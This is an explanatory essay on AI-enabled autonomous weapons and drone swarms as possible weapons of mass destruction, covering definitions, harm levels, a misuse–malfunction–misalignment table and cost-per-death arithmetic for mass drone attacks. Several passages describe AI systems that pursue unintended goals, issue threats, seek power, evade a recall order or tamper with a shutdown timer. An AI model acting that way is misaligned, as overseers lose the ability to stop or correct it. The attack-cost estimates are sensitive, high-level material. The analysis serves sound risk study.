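# AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction as an existential threat: arguments from weapons that work and from weapons that fail

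## Autonomous weapons, mass destruction and existential risk: what the terms mean

AI can contribute to mass killing in two main ways. It can run the weapon itself, as in a drone that finds and attacks people without a pilot, or it can help somebody make an older kind of weapon, chiefly a biological or chemical one. Many warnings about military AI concern mistakes, such as the wrong target, a false alarm, or a war that speeds up beyond anyone's control. Another worry is that weapons that do exactly what their users want might let a handful of people kill on a scale that used to take an army. The answer to whether such weapons could threaten humanity's survival depends mostly on evidence about drones, pathogens and politics, but also on the meaning of a few terms that governments, campaigners and researchers use in incompatible ways.

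### Autonomous weapons and swarms

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs American work in this area, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention ..." (to engage a target means to attack it). A missile that steers itself, tracks a tank and explodes without further help is only semi-autonomous if a person chose that particular tank. An operator-supervised weapon is autonomous because it picks its own targets, but a person watches it and can stop it.

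This broad definition requires no AI, and the target need not be a human being. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably meets it, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The directive does not cover mines, although they also go off without anyone choosing the victim.

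Other governments define autonomous weapons differently from the Pentagon. Scientific American's *Lethal AI Weapons Are on the Rise. What’s Next?* (2024) cites an analysis that found at least a dozen official definitions. Germany's includes self-awareness, which most researchers think is far beyond present AI. China's describes a weapon that learns by itself and exceeds what people expected of it. A government that uses such a definition can oppose autonomous weapons while building nearly anything the Pentagon would count as one. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for a broader definition that covers the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, because the software that chooses targets may not be in the drone. For the question of mass killing, the Pentagon's definition is mostly adequate because it depends on whether a person has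 to choose the victims.

By 2026 militaries had probably used weapons with all three degrees of autonomy, though the evidence for full autonomy is the weakest. The drones in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 strike on airfields deep inside Russia, were semi-autonomous because pilots chose the final targets, while onboard AI kept the drones on course when the radio signal dropped. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, point out that dozens of countries defend their warships with automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles. These guns count as operator-supervised because a crew can normally override them. The best recent example of full autonomy is Russia's V2U, an attack drone that can reportedly find, choose and strike a target with no radio link, though this description comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which is not a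 neutral source. UN investigators also reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator, but the manufacturer denies that they were acting autonomously.

Outsiders have trouble telling whether a weapon is autonomous because the difference may lie in a few lines of code, or only in the orders its crew follows. The American company Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission alone, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reported in March that lethal autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread development and that U.S. policy does not prohibit them. The Pentagon wants more autonomy, and in September 2026 it announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes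 together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives October 1, 2027 as the target date for a first working version.

A drone swarm is many uncrewed vehicles that share information and coordinate to reach a common objective. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drones and weapons of mass destruction, uses much the same definition in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. Drones launched together are not necessarily a swarm. The ten crude drones that Syrian rebels sent at a Russian base in January 2018 were a salvo, and nothing suggests that they were working together. Intel flew 2,018 drones at once that year, but display drones follow a choreography. The flight is good evidence that one company can control many drones at once, but much weaker evidence that they could find people in a city.

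Swarming and autonomy are separate properties, since a single drone may select its own targets and a swarm may carry only cameras. The argument about mass killing depends on armed systems that have both properties, or nearly so.

### What counts as a weapon of mass destruction

"Weapons of mass destruction" is an older and less clearly defined term. In 1948 the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments had to decide which weapons were not conventional. Its resolution, which the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction* (1979) restates, listed atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. It also included any future weapon with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or of the other weapons on the list. A future weapon could therefore qualify by being comparable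 to any one of them, even though the effects of an atomic bomb and a canister of gas can differ by a factor of thousands.

The commission could also have defined weapons of mass destruction by their damage alone, whatever their type. TIME's *ARMAMENTS* reported that Franklin Lindsay, an American adviser, proposed including any invention that could kill and destroy as widely as a plague, flood, famine or earthquake. Floods and earthquakes vary greatly in size, so this definition sets only a loose threshold.

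Definitions of weapons of mass destruction later multiplied. Carus (2012), in *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction" (Revised)*, examined them after the Pentagon put one of its commands in charge of combating such weapons, which raised the question of what counted as one. Carus found dozens of definitions with some official standing, and Kallenborn credits him with counting twenty in use by the U.S. government alone. Some are very broad. The definition in U.S. criminal law includes ordinary bombs and grenades, and prosecutors used it against the surviving Boston Marathon bomber, whose attack with two pressure-cooker bombs killed three people in 2013. A single drone with an explosive charge would probably qualify under that definition.

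A third, functional approach defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person or a very small group cause a great many deaths without an army. Such a weapon is scalable, meaning that deaths grow with the number of weapons bought rather than the number of people operating them. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and other campaigners base their case against small autonomous drones on this idea.

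Three examples show how much these approaches differ. The first is a battalion of several hundred soldiers with machine guns. It is a conventional force by the UN's list, but it can kill enough people to pass any modest threshold of deaths. At Babyn Yar, outside Kyiv, German SS and police units shot more than 33,000 Jews in two days in September 1941. If only the number of dead counted, guns would be weapons of mass destruction, and the term would cover most of the world's arsenals. The functional view excludes the battalion for what seems a good reason, which is that somebody has to assemble and command hundreds of soldiers, any of whom could in principle refuse.

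A nerve-agent attack falls under the UN's formula whatever its result. When the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, it killed about thirteen people and injured thousands. A threshold of a thousand deaths would exclude that attack, while a threshold of a thousand casualties, counting the injured, would include it. The functional view also includes it, but slightly awkwardly, because although only a few people released the gas, a large and wealthy organisation supported them. Drones raise the same question of whether to count the people who make a weapon or only those who use it.

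Under the UN's formula, a swarm of 10,000 armed drones, each able to kill at most one person, could count as a new weapon comparable with a chemical one, or fail to count because it falls well short of an atomic bomb. Kallenborn would classify armed and fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction, partly because a buyer can always add more drones. Under the functional view, the answer depends on how the swarm is controlled. It fully meets the definition if one order releases all the drones to choose their own victims, but not if every drone needs a pilot, because the swarm then requires 10,000 people, as a conventional force might.

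Full autonomy makes mass killing by a few people much easier, but it may not be strictly necessary. A rule that a person must approve each attack would slow a lone killer down without forcing them to recruit anyone. An operator who approved one target every ten seconds would get through 10,000 in about 28 hours. Under the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator can also select a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks, so a single approval can cover many attacks.

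### Four levels of harm

None of these definitions specifies how much harm is at stake. People who call a weapon catastrophic can mean anything from casualties in one city to human extinction, so it helps to separate four levels of harm.

| Level | Size | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty attack | Thousands of deaths | The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people |
| Destruction of a city | About 100,000 deaths | Estimates for Hiroshima in 1945 run from about 70,000 to 140,000 |
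| Global catastrophe | At least a million deaths, across several regions | The Covid-19 pandemic |
| Existential catastrophe | Human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects | None so far |

Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as an event, or a series of directly connected events, that kills at least a million people over a period of minutes to several years. The deaths must also occur in more than one region, so an attack that killed two million people in a single country would not count. They needed a threshold because military AI produces borderline cases that asteroids and supervolcanoes mostly do not, but they admit that any threshold is open to challenge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković had earlier given only a loose range, in which 10,000 deaths might not qualify and 10 million deaths, or ten trillion dollars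 of damage, would. They also allowed that some region of the world might escape unharmed.

The fourth level differs in kind from the other three. A million deaths would be roughly one in 8,000 of the people now alive, so an event could pass the third threshold and leave almost everyone living. The gap from there to extinction is far larger than the gap between any two of the lower levels. The definition, which goes back to a paper Bostrom published in 2002, also covers outcomes other than extinction, for which the number of deaths is the wrong measure. A civilisation that collapsed and never recovered would count, and so might a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if it killed comparatively few people on its way to power.

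The label "weapon of mass destruction" therefore doesn't establish whether a weapon could reach the last two levels. Sarin is on the UN's list, but the attack in Tokyo did not reach even the first level. The Hiroshima bomb, which is the UN's own yardstick, destroyed one city. About ten such attacks, spread over several regions, would make a global catastrophe, and humanity would survive it. The label does matter legally, because the Seabed Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty restrict where states may place weapons of mass destruction but don't define them precisely. Diplomats therefore have good reason to care whether swarms belong in the category. But anyone who argues that swarms are an existential threat because they are weapons of mass destruction still has to show that swarms could cause harm on that scale.

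### The letter and the film

Public argument over these weapons grew rapidly from July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter from AI and robotics researchers. The signatories called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. In 2017 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, showed a short film called *Slaughterbots* at a UN meeting on conventional weapons. In the film, swarms of tiny drones hunt down activists and politicians, and their manufacturer boasts that $25 million worth of them could wipe out half a city. People now use the film's name for a small, cheap autonomous drone built to find and kill one person.

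Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's first directive on autonomy, soon objected in print that governments were unlikely to mass-produce such drones for use against crowds, and that defences against them already existed. Russell, Aguirre and two colleagues wrote a reply. Others defended autonomous weapons by arguing that greater accuracy might spare civilians.

The campaigners have always made more than one argument. *An introduction to the issue of Autonomous Weapons* (Jones, 2021), written for the institute, uses "slaughterbots" for any AI weapon that selects and kills people without human intervention. It lists both unpredictability and the potential for weapons of mass destruction among the dangers. These two dangers fit together awkwardly, because a weapon that its owner cannot predict is an unreliable way to kill exactly the people its owner has picked.

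## What it means for a weapon to be competent or to malfunction

Whether a weapon works depends on who is using it. Suppose a drone can find people, fly to them and kill them, but cannot tell a soldier from a farmer. An army that follows the laws of war could not use it near a village and would consider it defective. The same drone would work for someone who wanted to kill everyone in the village.

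The phrase "works as designed" combines three separate questions: whether the weapon does what its user wants, whether the user wants to cause wrongful harm, and whether the result complies with the law. The second question specifies wrongful harm, such as the killing of civilians, because every weapon is meant to cause harm of some kind. If a drone shoots surrendering soldiers on a commander's order, it does what its user wants, but the killing is illegal. If a murderer's drone crashes before it reaches anyone, it fails its user, and the failure prevents wrongful harm. The laws of war allow some civilian deaths if the attacker does not aim at civilians and the expected deaths are not excessive compared with the military gain, so a weapon that works perfectly can kill a family in a lawful strike.

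### Whose intention counts

Most technical definitions depend only on whether a system does what someone wants, and they disagree about whose wishes matter. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, defines a failure as a system no longer behaving as its human operator intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines reliability by the intentions of the developer or the user. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from Google DeepMind, give the developer priority by defining misuse as a user's deliberate use of AI to cause harm against the developer's wishes.

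That last definition suits a company whose chatbot a criminal might abuse, but it suits weapons poorly. A firm that knowingly sells killer drones to a death squad has the same intention as its customer, so the definition would not count the squad's killings as misuse. For weapons, it makes more sense to define these terms by what the user intends. Misuse then means that a system does what its user intends and the user intends wrongful harm, while a malfunction is behaviour the user did not intend. Competence is how reliably the system achieves what the user wants, good or bad.

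The US Department of Defense directive aims to limit failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which it defines by both intention and law. The term covers force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Combining intention and law does little harm for an army that means to obey the law. But if a commander means to massacre a crowd, the attack is both intended and unlawful, and the definition leaves it unclear whether the weapon has malfunctioned.

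No weapon is perfectly reliable, so someone has to decide how much error counts as a malfunction. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) borrow an idea from engineering that they call a tolerance level, the degree of reliability a system ought to meet. If a 7-ton truck brings down a bridge designed for vehicles of up to 5 tons, the driver is to blame and the bridge was sound. For an armed robot, the tolerance level would specify how reliably it attacks only appropriate targets, and their example is a robot that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. They argue that such a standard could be acceptable if the robots put civilians at less risk than human soldiers would, and if the risk were as low as the technology allowed.

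Investigators could not tell from one civilian death whether a robot met that standard, just as doctors cannot tell from one patient's hallucinations whether a malaria drug causes them too often. Investigators would need the records of many attacks, which a military may not want to share.

A mass killer would tolerate a far higher failure rate. The Future of Life Institute's essay *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* assumes in its cost estimate that half of all slaughterbots fail, which only doubles the cost per death. Even hitting the wrong person hardly counts as an error for a user who does not care who dies.

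### The abilities inside competence

Competence in a weapon aimed at people involves at least five abilities. The weapon has to find people, reach them despite walls, weather and defences, and kill them. It may also have to discriminate between them. Finally, it has to obey commands, which includes waiting for release, staying inside the chosen area and stopping when told to.

A law-abiding army needs all five, while an indiscriminate killer needs only the first three and enough obedience that the drones do not launch early or attack their owner. Many of the most worrying users fall between the two because they want to kill a particular group. The Future of Life Institute essay lists ethnicity, language, clothing and individual faces as possible criteria for choosing victims. Matching a face or a uniform is probably much easier than judging whether a man holding a rifle is trying to surrender.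 Progress in discrimination could therefore help someone planning a genocide well before it is sufficient to comply with the laws of war.

The essay also claims, more broadly, that building an effective weapon may be much simpler than building a lawful one. It suggests that lawful behaviour may be "AGI-complete", meaning it would require an AI with general human-level understanding. That seems plausible for a crowded town but too strong as a general rule, because a weapon's competence depends on where it is used. Scharre pointed out in 2016 that armies could probably already use autonomous weapons lawfully in limited situations, such as against military vehicles or under the sea where there are no civilians, provided they restricted the weapons tightly in time and space.

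According to the Future of Life Institute essay, early autonomous weapons are dangerous because they are incompetent, and later ones because they are competent. This may be roughly right as history, but the five abilities need not improve together. A drone that is excellent at reaching and killing people but poor at telling them apart is dangerous for both reasons.

### The destructive function and the control function

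A weapon's destructive function consists mostly of reaching and killing people. Its control function determines when and whom it attacks, so it includes discrimination and obedience. Finding people belongs partly to both functions. A landmine has an effective destructive function but almost no control function, only a trigger that responds to weight. The soldier supplies the control function for a rifle. Autonomy moves more of the control function into the machine without necessarily making the explosive more powerful.

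Scharre similarly distinguishes a system's inherent hazard from the type of human control over it. The hazard depends on the task, the armament and the surroundings, so a weapon with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser. He uses "damage potential" for the harm a failing system could do before anyone corrected it. This grows with the hazard, the delay before a person can step in, and the weapon's speed, ammunition and range. An intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs therefore has far more damage potential than a quadcopter with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous.

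When a weapon's destructive function fails, the bomb does not go off and fewer people usually die. When only the control function fails, the weapon attacks the wrong people or at the wrong time, and in the worst case continues until it runs out of ammunition. Any catastrophe that begins with a malfunction therefore still requires a lot of machinery to work. For instance, a false alarm could start a nuclear war only if the missiles then fly and the warheads explode.

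### Capable or not, obedient or not

A table can separate misuse, malfunction and misalignment by whether a system is capable and whether it is obedient. A system is capable, in this sense, if it can achieve whatever aim it is pursuing. It is obedient if its user set that aim and can change it or stop the system.

| | Obedient | Not obedient |
|---|---|---|
| Capable | Intended use, which is misuse if the user intends wrongful harm. Example: a swarm kills exactly the people its owner selected | Misalignment. Example: an AI system skilfully pursues an aim that nobody meant it to have |
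| Not capable | Ordinary malfunction. Example: an army sends a drone after soldiers and it hits farmers | Malfunction with little power behind it. Example: a drone with corrupted software flies in circles |

The drone that cannot tell soldiers from farmers belongs in the lower left when an army uses it and in the upper left when a murderer does, because whether a weapon is capable depends on what its user is trying to do. Weapons in the lower row are still dangerous. The drone that hits farmers has a working explosive, and many such drones could kill many farmers. The table sorts harms by cause and gives little indication of their size.

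Misalignment is the hardest entry to grasp because a misaligned system is out of its user's control and yet very good at something. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still navigate, but it had learned the wrong aim. An agent that headed for the coin and kept hitting walls would have had the right aim and too little skill. The report also mentions an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, threaten and hack them. Nobody had intended those messages, but a chatbot that cannot carry out such threats belongs in the lower right.

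The serious worry is about far more powerful systems. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses humans at virtually all intellectual work and could overpower humanity. If such a system had a goal its designers did not intend, it would have a reason to take control from people, because power and resources would help it achieve almost any version of that goal. If it were aligned, meaning that it tried to do what its users wanted, anyone who controlled it could use it to dominate everybody else. A would-be dictator could not rely on a misaligned system, because it would not carry out the plan. Both catastrophes therefore require a highly capable system, but they differ in whether that system does what its users want.

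One objection to the takeover half of this argument is that an AI might have no overall goal, only a collection of habits, each triggered in particular situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that planning is so useful that AGI would probably be able to do it, and that training could also favour power-seeking habits. They consider the argument credible but unproven, which seems fair. They also conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse. A technique that moves a capable system from the right column of the table to the left makes it less likely to take over but more useful to a tyrant, although they think some approaches might avoid this trade-off.

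A weapon can therefore be competent and malfunction at the same time. A misaligned system has malfunctioned by its user's standard, but it may be performing very well at the aim that steers it. Shah and colleagues distinguish mistakes from misalignment because the two call for different safeguards. An AI makes a mistake when it causes harm without knowing that it will, and ordinary testing can catch many such cases. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend (they use "know" very broadly), and they recommend treating it as an untrusted insider, with restricted access and constant monitoring.

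They expect mistakes to cause severe harm much less often than misuse or misalignment. This is less reassuring for weapons than for most software, because one precaution they recommend against mistakes is to keep AI out of situations where the stakes are extreme, and a military that arms an AI system has often already given up that precaution.

### Hacked, mistaken, stray and insubordinate weapons

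If an enemy hacks a swarm and turns it on the owner's troops, the swarm is capable and obedient, but to the enemy. To the owner, this is a malfunction. The Pentagon's 2012 directive, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, included jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and other enemy action among the causes of failure. To the hacker, the swarm works and the attack is misuse. Both descriptions are correct, so the table gives a single answer only once someone specifies the user. A jammed swarm, by contrast, may fall out of the sky, and then neither side has a capable weapon.

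A mistaken order raises the question of what a weapon should obey. Suppose an officer types the wrong coordinates and the drones destroy a hospital, as ordered. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the current Pentagon directive still lists human error among the possible causes of failure. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* instead gives human error its own column, which includes a wrong command to a robotic army. It has separate columns for bugs in the AI and for human terror, which includes slaughterbot swarms.

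Their separation seems more useful here, because better target recognition would not have saved the hospital. The officer's mistake does resemble one source of misalignment, in which people give an AI a goal that only approximates what they meant. The difference shows when the officer notices the mistake and recalls the drones. If they turn back, they were obedient and the fault was human, but if they evade the recall, the system is misaligned.

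A weapon can also stop being obedient without changing at all, if its user's wishes change but its instructions stay the same. For example, it might keep hunting enemy soldiers after a peace treaty because no signal can reach it. Such a weapon usually runs out of fuel or ammunition, though mines can remain deadly for decades, and Turchin and Denkenberger speculate about drones that recharge from sunlight between short flights. The stray weapon is capable and no longer obedient, which puts it in the same cell as misalignment. But the word fits poorly, because the weapon's only aim is one its user gave it, and it does nothing to avoid being switched off. A timer that disabled it after a week would solve the problem, but might not stop a misaligned system that was clever enough to tamper with the timer.

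The table is least helpful for a system that refuses an order to shoot prisoners. The system is capable and disobedient, so it falls in the same table cell as an AI that seizes power, even though the law requires that refusal. The commander would call it defective. The *International AI Safety Report* defines misalignment as conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context, so the same refusal can be misaligned with the commander's intentions but aligned with those of nearly everyone else.

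The Future of Life Institute essay describes a dilemma. A weapon that can disobey its user might become impossible to correct, but one that cannot disobey removes the barrier that human soldiers sometimes provide when they refuse to commit an atrocity. The dilemma is less severe if the weapon can disobey only by holding fire, since it would not be choosing new victims. But it might still wrongly refuse a lawful order in the middle of a battle, and whoever controls the software could remove its ability to refuse.

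### How the standard classifications sort these cases

AI risks are usually divided into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where AI behaves in unintended ways. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that this division leaves out a third kind of risk, which it calls structural. Technology can cause harm by changing the incentives that people and states face, even when it works as intended and nobody misuses it. The paper's historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and some historians think this helped to bring on the war.

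The *International AI Safety Report* also has three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks are effects of widespread deployment, such as effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and decide for themselves, and are not the same as structural risks. The report deals with general-purpose AI, so a drone with software built only for targeting mostly falls outside it, but its categories can still apply to weapons.

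| Case | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist releases a swarm that works | Misuse | Malicious use |
| An army's drone takes a farmer for a soldier | Accident | Malfunction (reliability) |
| A misaligned AI takes control of weapons | Accident | Malfunction (loss of control) |
| An enemy hacks a swarm | Both misuse and accident | Both malicious use and malfunction |
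| AI makes two states fear a surprise attack, and one strikes first | Structural risk | No obvious place |

Both schemes put a drone that works badly and a highly capable misaligned AI under the same heading. This is consistent, since neither does what its user intended, but it can mislead readers who take "malfunction" to mean that a system has become less capable. The *International AI Safety Report* avoids this confusion by discussing reliability and loss of control under separate headings within its section on malfunctions. It also distinguishes between whether an AI has dangerous capabilities and whether it tends to use them against people's intentions.

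Real events also fit more than one category. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Turchin and Denkenberger use the crash as an example of human error, because the safety driver was not watching the road, but they also conclude that the AI needed to recognise pedestrians better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car detected the victim early enough to stop but that engineers had switched off its emergency brake. On their account, better detection would not have prevented the crash. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

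The choice of category matters because it suggests a remedy. People who see misuse try to keep technology away from those with bad motives, and people who see an accident ask for more careful engineering. Neither remedy helps much when changing any single person or system would leave the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of AI that lets a state track its rival's hidden missiles and submarines. The rival, afraid of losing its ability to retaliate, might strike first in a crisis, even if every system on both sides was reliable and under control. The two-by-two table covers only one system and one user, so such a war doesn't fit in any of its cells.

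## The argument that autonomous weapons scale to mass killing

The argument about mass killing concerns weapons that work as their user intends, used by someone who intends wrongful harm. The diplomatic debate, however, began with a 2013 UN report warning that autonomous weapons might hit civilians by accident. Russell, who joined the debate that year, writes in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology) that he now considers the focus on accidental targeting a strategic mistake. It invites the reply that better target recognition will solve the problem, and it draws attention away from what happens when the weapons work.

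Russell doubted that moral arguments would move governments, so he appealed to their self-interest when he addressed diplomats in Geneva in 2015. He cited as precedent a 1966 letter in which American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson that biological weapons, once perfected, would become cheap weapons of mass extermination. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 after concluding that they would make the United States less secure. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, made a similar appeal in an interview with TNW (2021), saying that militarily dominant countries would lose most from autonomous weapons because the weapons are so cheap.

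### The premises

Russell, Aguirre, Tegmark and others have put the argument in several forms, but it has roughly these premises:

1. Autonomy removes the need for one operator per weapon.
2. Each weapon is cheap.
3. Each weapon can find a person and kill them.
4. An attacker can obtain enough weapons and deliver them close enough to the victims.
5. Defences do not stop most of them.
6. Somebody who can afford the attack will want to carry it out.

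If the first five claims are true, money rather than manpower limits how many people a small group can kill. The claim about motive is necessary only for the further conclusion that somebody will carry out a mass killing.

The argument's supporters have sometimes stated its conclusion cautiously. Scharre, in an article that CNAS (2017) excerpted, called the future in *Slaughterbots* science fiction. *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), a blog post, reproduces part of the reply by Russell, Aguirre and their colleagues, who say only that they still find it plausible that such weapons could one day cause mass destruction, which is weaker than predicting that they will. The political theorist Alex Leveringhaus, in the University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military*, doubts that small anti-personnel weapons are on a par with weapons of mass destruction.

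### From autonomy to scale

Russell's central claim, made in the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), is that scalability is a "logical consequence" of autonomy. By his definition, a process is scalable if doing a million times more of it takes only a million times more hardware. *Tools of war and virtue*, a paper on military ethics, quotes Russell's book, which gives the example of Google handling about five billion searches a day with millions of computers rather than millions of employees.

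Each gun needs somebody to fire it. Jones (2021) writes in *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped* that an army that wants to do twice as much harm with twice as many guns must also recruit twice as many soldiers. Piloted drones are limited in the same way, but less so, since one pilot can fly several in a day, one after another. Autonomous drones can all attack at once, before people have had much time to take shelter.

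Russell's claim is true almost by definition when it comes to choosing victims. If nobody has to select the targets, a shortage of people to select them cannot limit the number of deaths. But someone still has to charge, load, transport and release the drones, and some of that labour grows with the number of weapons. Russell mentions hearing that a large military drone may need up to 15 people for tasks such as launch, recovery, maintenance and navigation. A drone the size of a pizza box needs far fewer, but 200,000 of them would still be a lot of work. The important change is that the attacker can buy most of this labour. A soldier with a rifle has to agree to shoot, but factory workers and truck drivers need not take part in the killing or even know about it.

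The same idea underlies the functional definition of a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person cause many deaths without an army. Aguirre defends that definition in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, his 2020 essay for the Future of Life Institute, by arguing against other possible criteria. Widespread physical destruction cannot be essential, because chemical and biological weapons leave buildings standing. Indiscriminate killing cannot be essential either, because a pathogen engineered to attack only people with certain genes would almost certainly still count, and might be more worrying than an ordinary one.

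In his essay for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn argues that swarms should be classified as weapons of mass destruction because their harm can be scaled up and because they cannot tell soldiers from civilians. He and Aguirre agree on how to classify the swarms that somebody could build soon. A swarm that could distinguish perfectly between soldiers and civilians would still meet Aguirre's definition, but only Kallenborn's argument about scalable harm would apply to it.

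Autonomy adds much less to a small attack. Russell (2022), in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, says that a few home-made autonomous weapons would not be a very different threat from a few piloted ones, which armed groups can already use. He expects either kind to raise the civilian deaths in a typical atrocity from double to triple digits. He thinks autonomous weapons could make assassination more of a problem, because they would have no radio link to jam or trace. He sees the "real threat" in very large numbers of autonomous weapons, which could cause tens of thousands of casualties and eventually millions.

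### The arithmetic

The argument usually assumes that each drone kills at most one person. A drone then has to get through four stages: the attacker delivers it to the area, it passes the defences, it finds a person, and it kills them. Let *d*, *s*, *f* and *k* be the chances of success at each stage, given that the drone got through the stages before. The combined chance of success, *p*, is

*p* = *d* × *s* × *f* × *k*

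If the attacker buys *N* drones at a cost of *c* each, including delivery, then

expected deaths = *N* × *p*

cost per death = *c* / *p*

In Aguirre's example, a drone costs $100 to mass-produce. He doubles this to $200 to cover delivery and assumes half the drones succeed, which gives $400 per death. Killing 100,000 people, about as many as died at Hiroshima, would take 200,000 drones and $40 million.

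The 50% figure is an assumption. If it were 5%, the same attack would need two million drones and cost $400 million, or $4,000 per death.

| Combined chance of success | Drones for 100,000 deaths | Cost per death | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (Aguirre's assumption) | 200,000 | $400 | $40 million |
| 5% | 2 million | $4,000 | $400 million |
| 0.5% | 20 million | $40,000 | $4 billion |

The price is just as uncertain. Russell has suggested lower figures than Aguirre's, with $10 per weapon in Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?* (2015) and as little as the price of a landmine, about £6, in his 2023 evidence to the House of Lords. These are guesses about what mass production could eventually achieve. At $10 a drone, doubled for delivery, a 5% success rate would bring the cost back to $400 per death. At $1,000 a drone, also doubled, Aguirre's 50% success rate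 would give $4,000.

### How much failure the conclusion can absorb

A weapon that succeeds 5% of the time is rather bad. The success rate would be that low if each of the four stages worked slightly less than half the time, or if a defence stopped nine out of every ten of Aguirre's drones that would otherwise have succeeded. The premise that defences do not stop most of the drones is therefore stronger than the argument needs, because a city whose defence did stop most of them would still be vulnerable to an attacker with ten times the money.

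When more of the weapons fail, fewer groups can afford the attack. Kallenborn cites estimates that Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, had around a billion dollars. Such a group could in principle afford the attack at 5%, but very few terrorist groups are that rich. At 0.5% the attack would cost $4 billion, and the plausible attackers are mostly states, which can already kill 100,000 people in other ways. So the claim that a small group could destroy a city's population depends more on how well the weapons work than the claim that some attacker could.

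A lower success rate makes an attack harder as well as more expensive, because the attacker needs more drones, and two million are much harder to make, hide and move than 200,000. Russell accepts that attacks on whole cities would require large-scale manufacturing, and he told the Lords that he did not think ISIS could have set up a factory producing millions of these weapons.

The formula treats *p* as fixed, but *p* probably depends on *N*. A larger attack might exhaust the defenders' ammunition, which would raise *p*, but it might also run out of people who are easy to reach, which would lower it. Suppose 100,000 drones each pick a victim at random, and each kills that person unless another drone already has. If a million people are within reach, about 95,000 die. If everyone else is indoors and only 100,000 people are within reach, about 63,000 die. In the second case, doubling the number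 of drones would not double the deaths.

The same expected number of deaths can come from very different outcomes. If two million drones each have a 5% chance of killing one person, and they fail independently, about 100,000 people die. If instead a shared fault disables every drone in nine attacks out of ten, and half the drones succeed in the tenth, the expected number of deaths is still 100,000, but there is a 90% chance that no one dies and a 10% chance that a million people do. This kind of shared fault, called a common-mode failure, matters especially for drones because they may all run the same software.

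Russell mostly sets this problem aside when he discusses reliability. In the article on banning autonomous weapons, he says that a weapon that works 80% of the time is perfectly adequate by military standards, and that an attacker worried about failure could send three. If the three fail independently, at least one succeeds about 99% of the time. But all three may fail for the same reason if the target is wearing or carrying something that confuses the software. Russell described this weakness in evidence that the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee published as *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). He said that someone who knows a weapon's recognition software could print a pattern on a tank that makes the software identify it as an ostrich. Protecting a whole city's population this way would be harder, since the defenders would need to know the software in advance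 and reach everybody.

### What the weapon needs to be able to do

Russell told the committee that a self-driving car needs "eight 9s" of reliability, meaning it works 99.999999% of the time, while a weapon would typically need only one 9, or 90%, "if that". A car has to cope with unusual situations, such as a policeman and a flock of sheep on the road at the same time. If a drone can't handle a situation, it can simply crash, since its owner has others.

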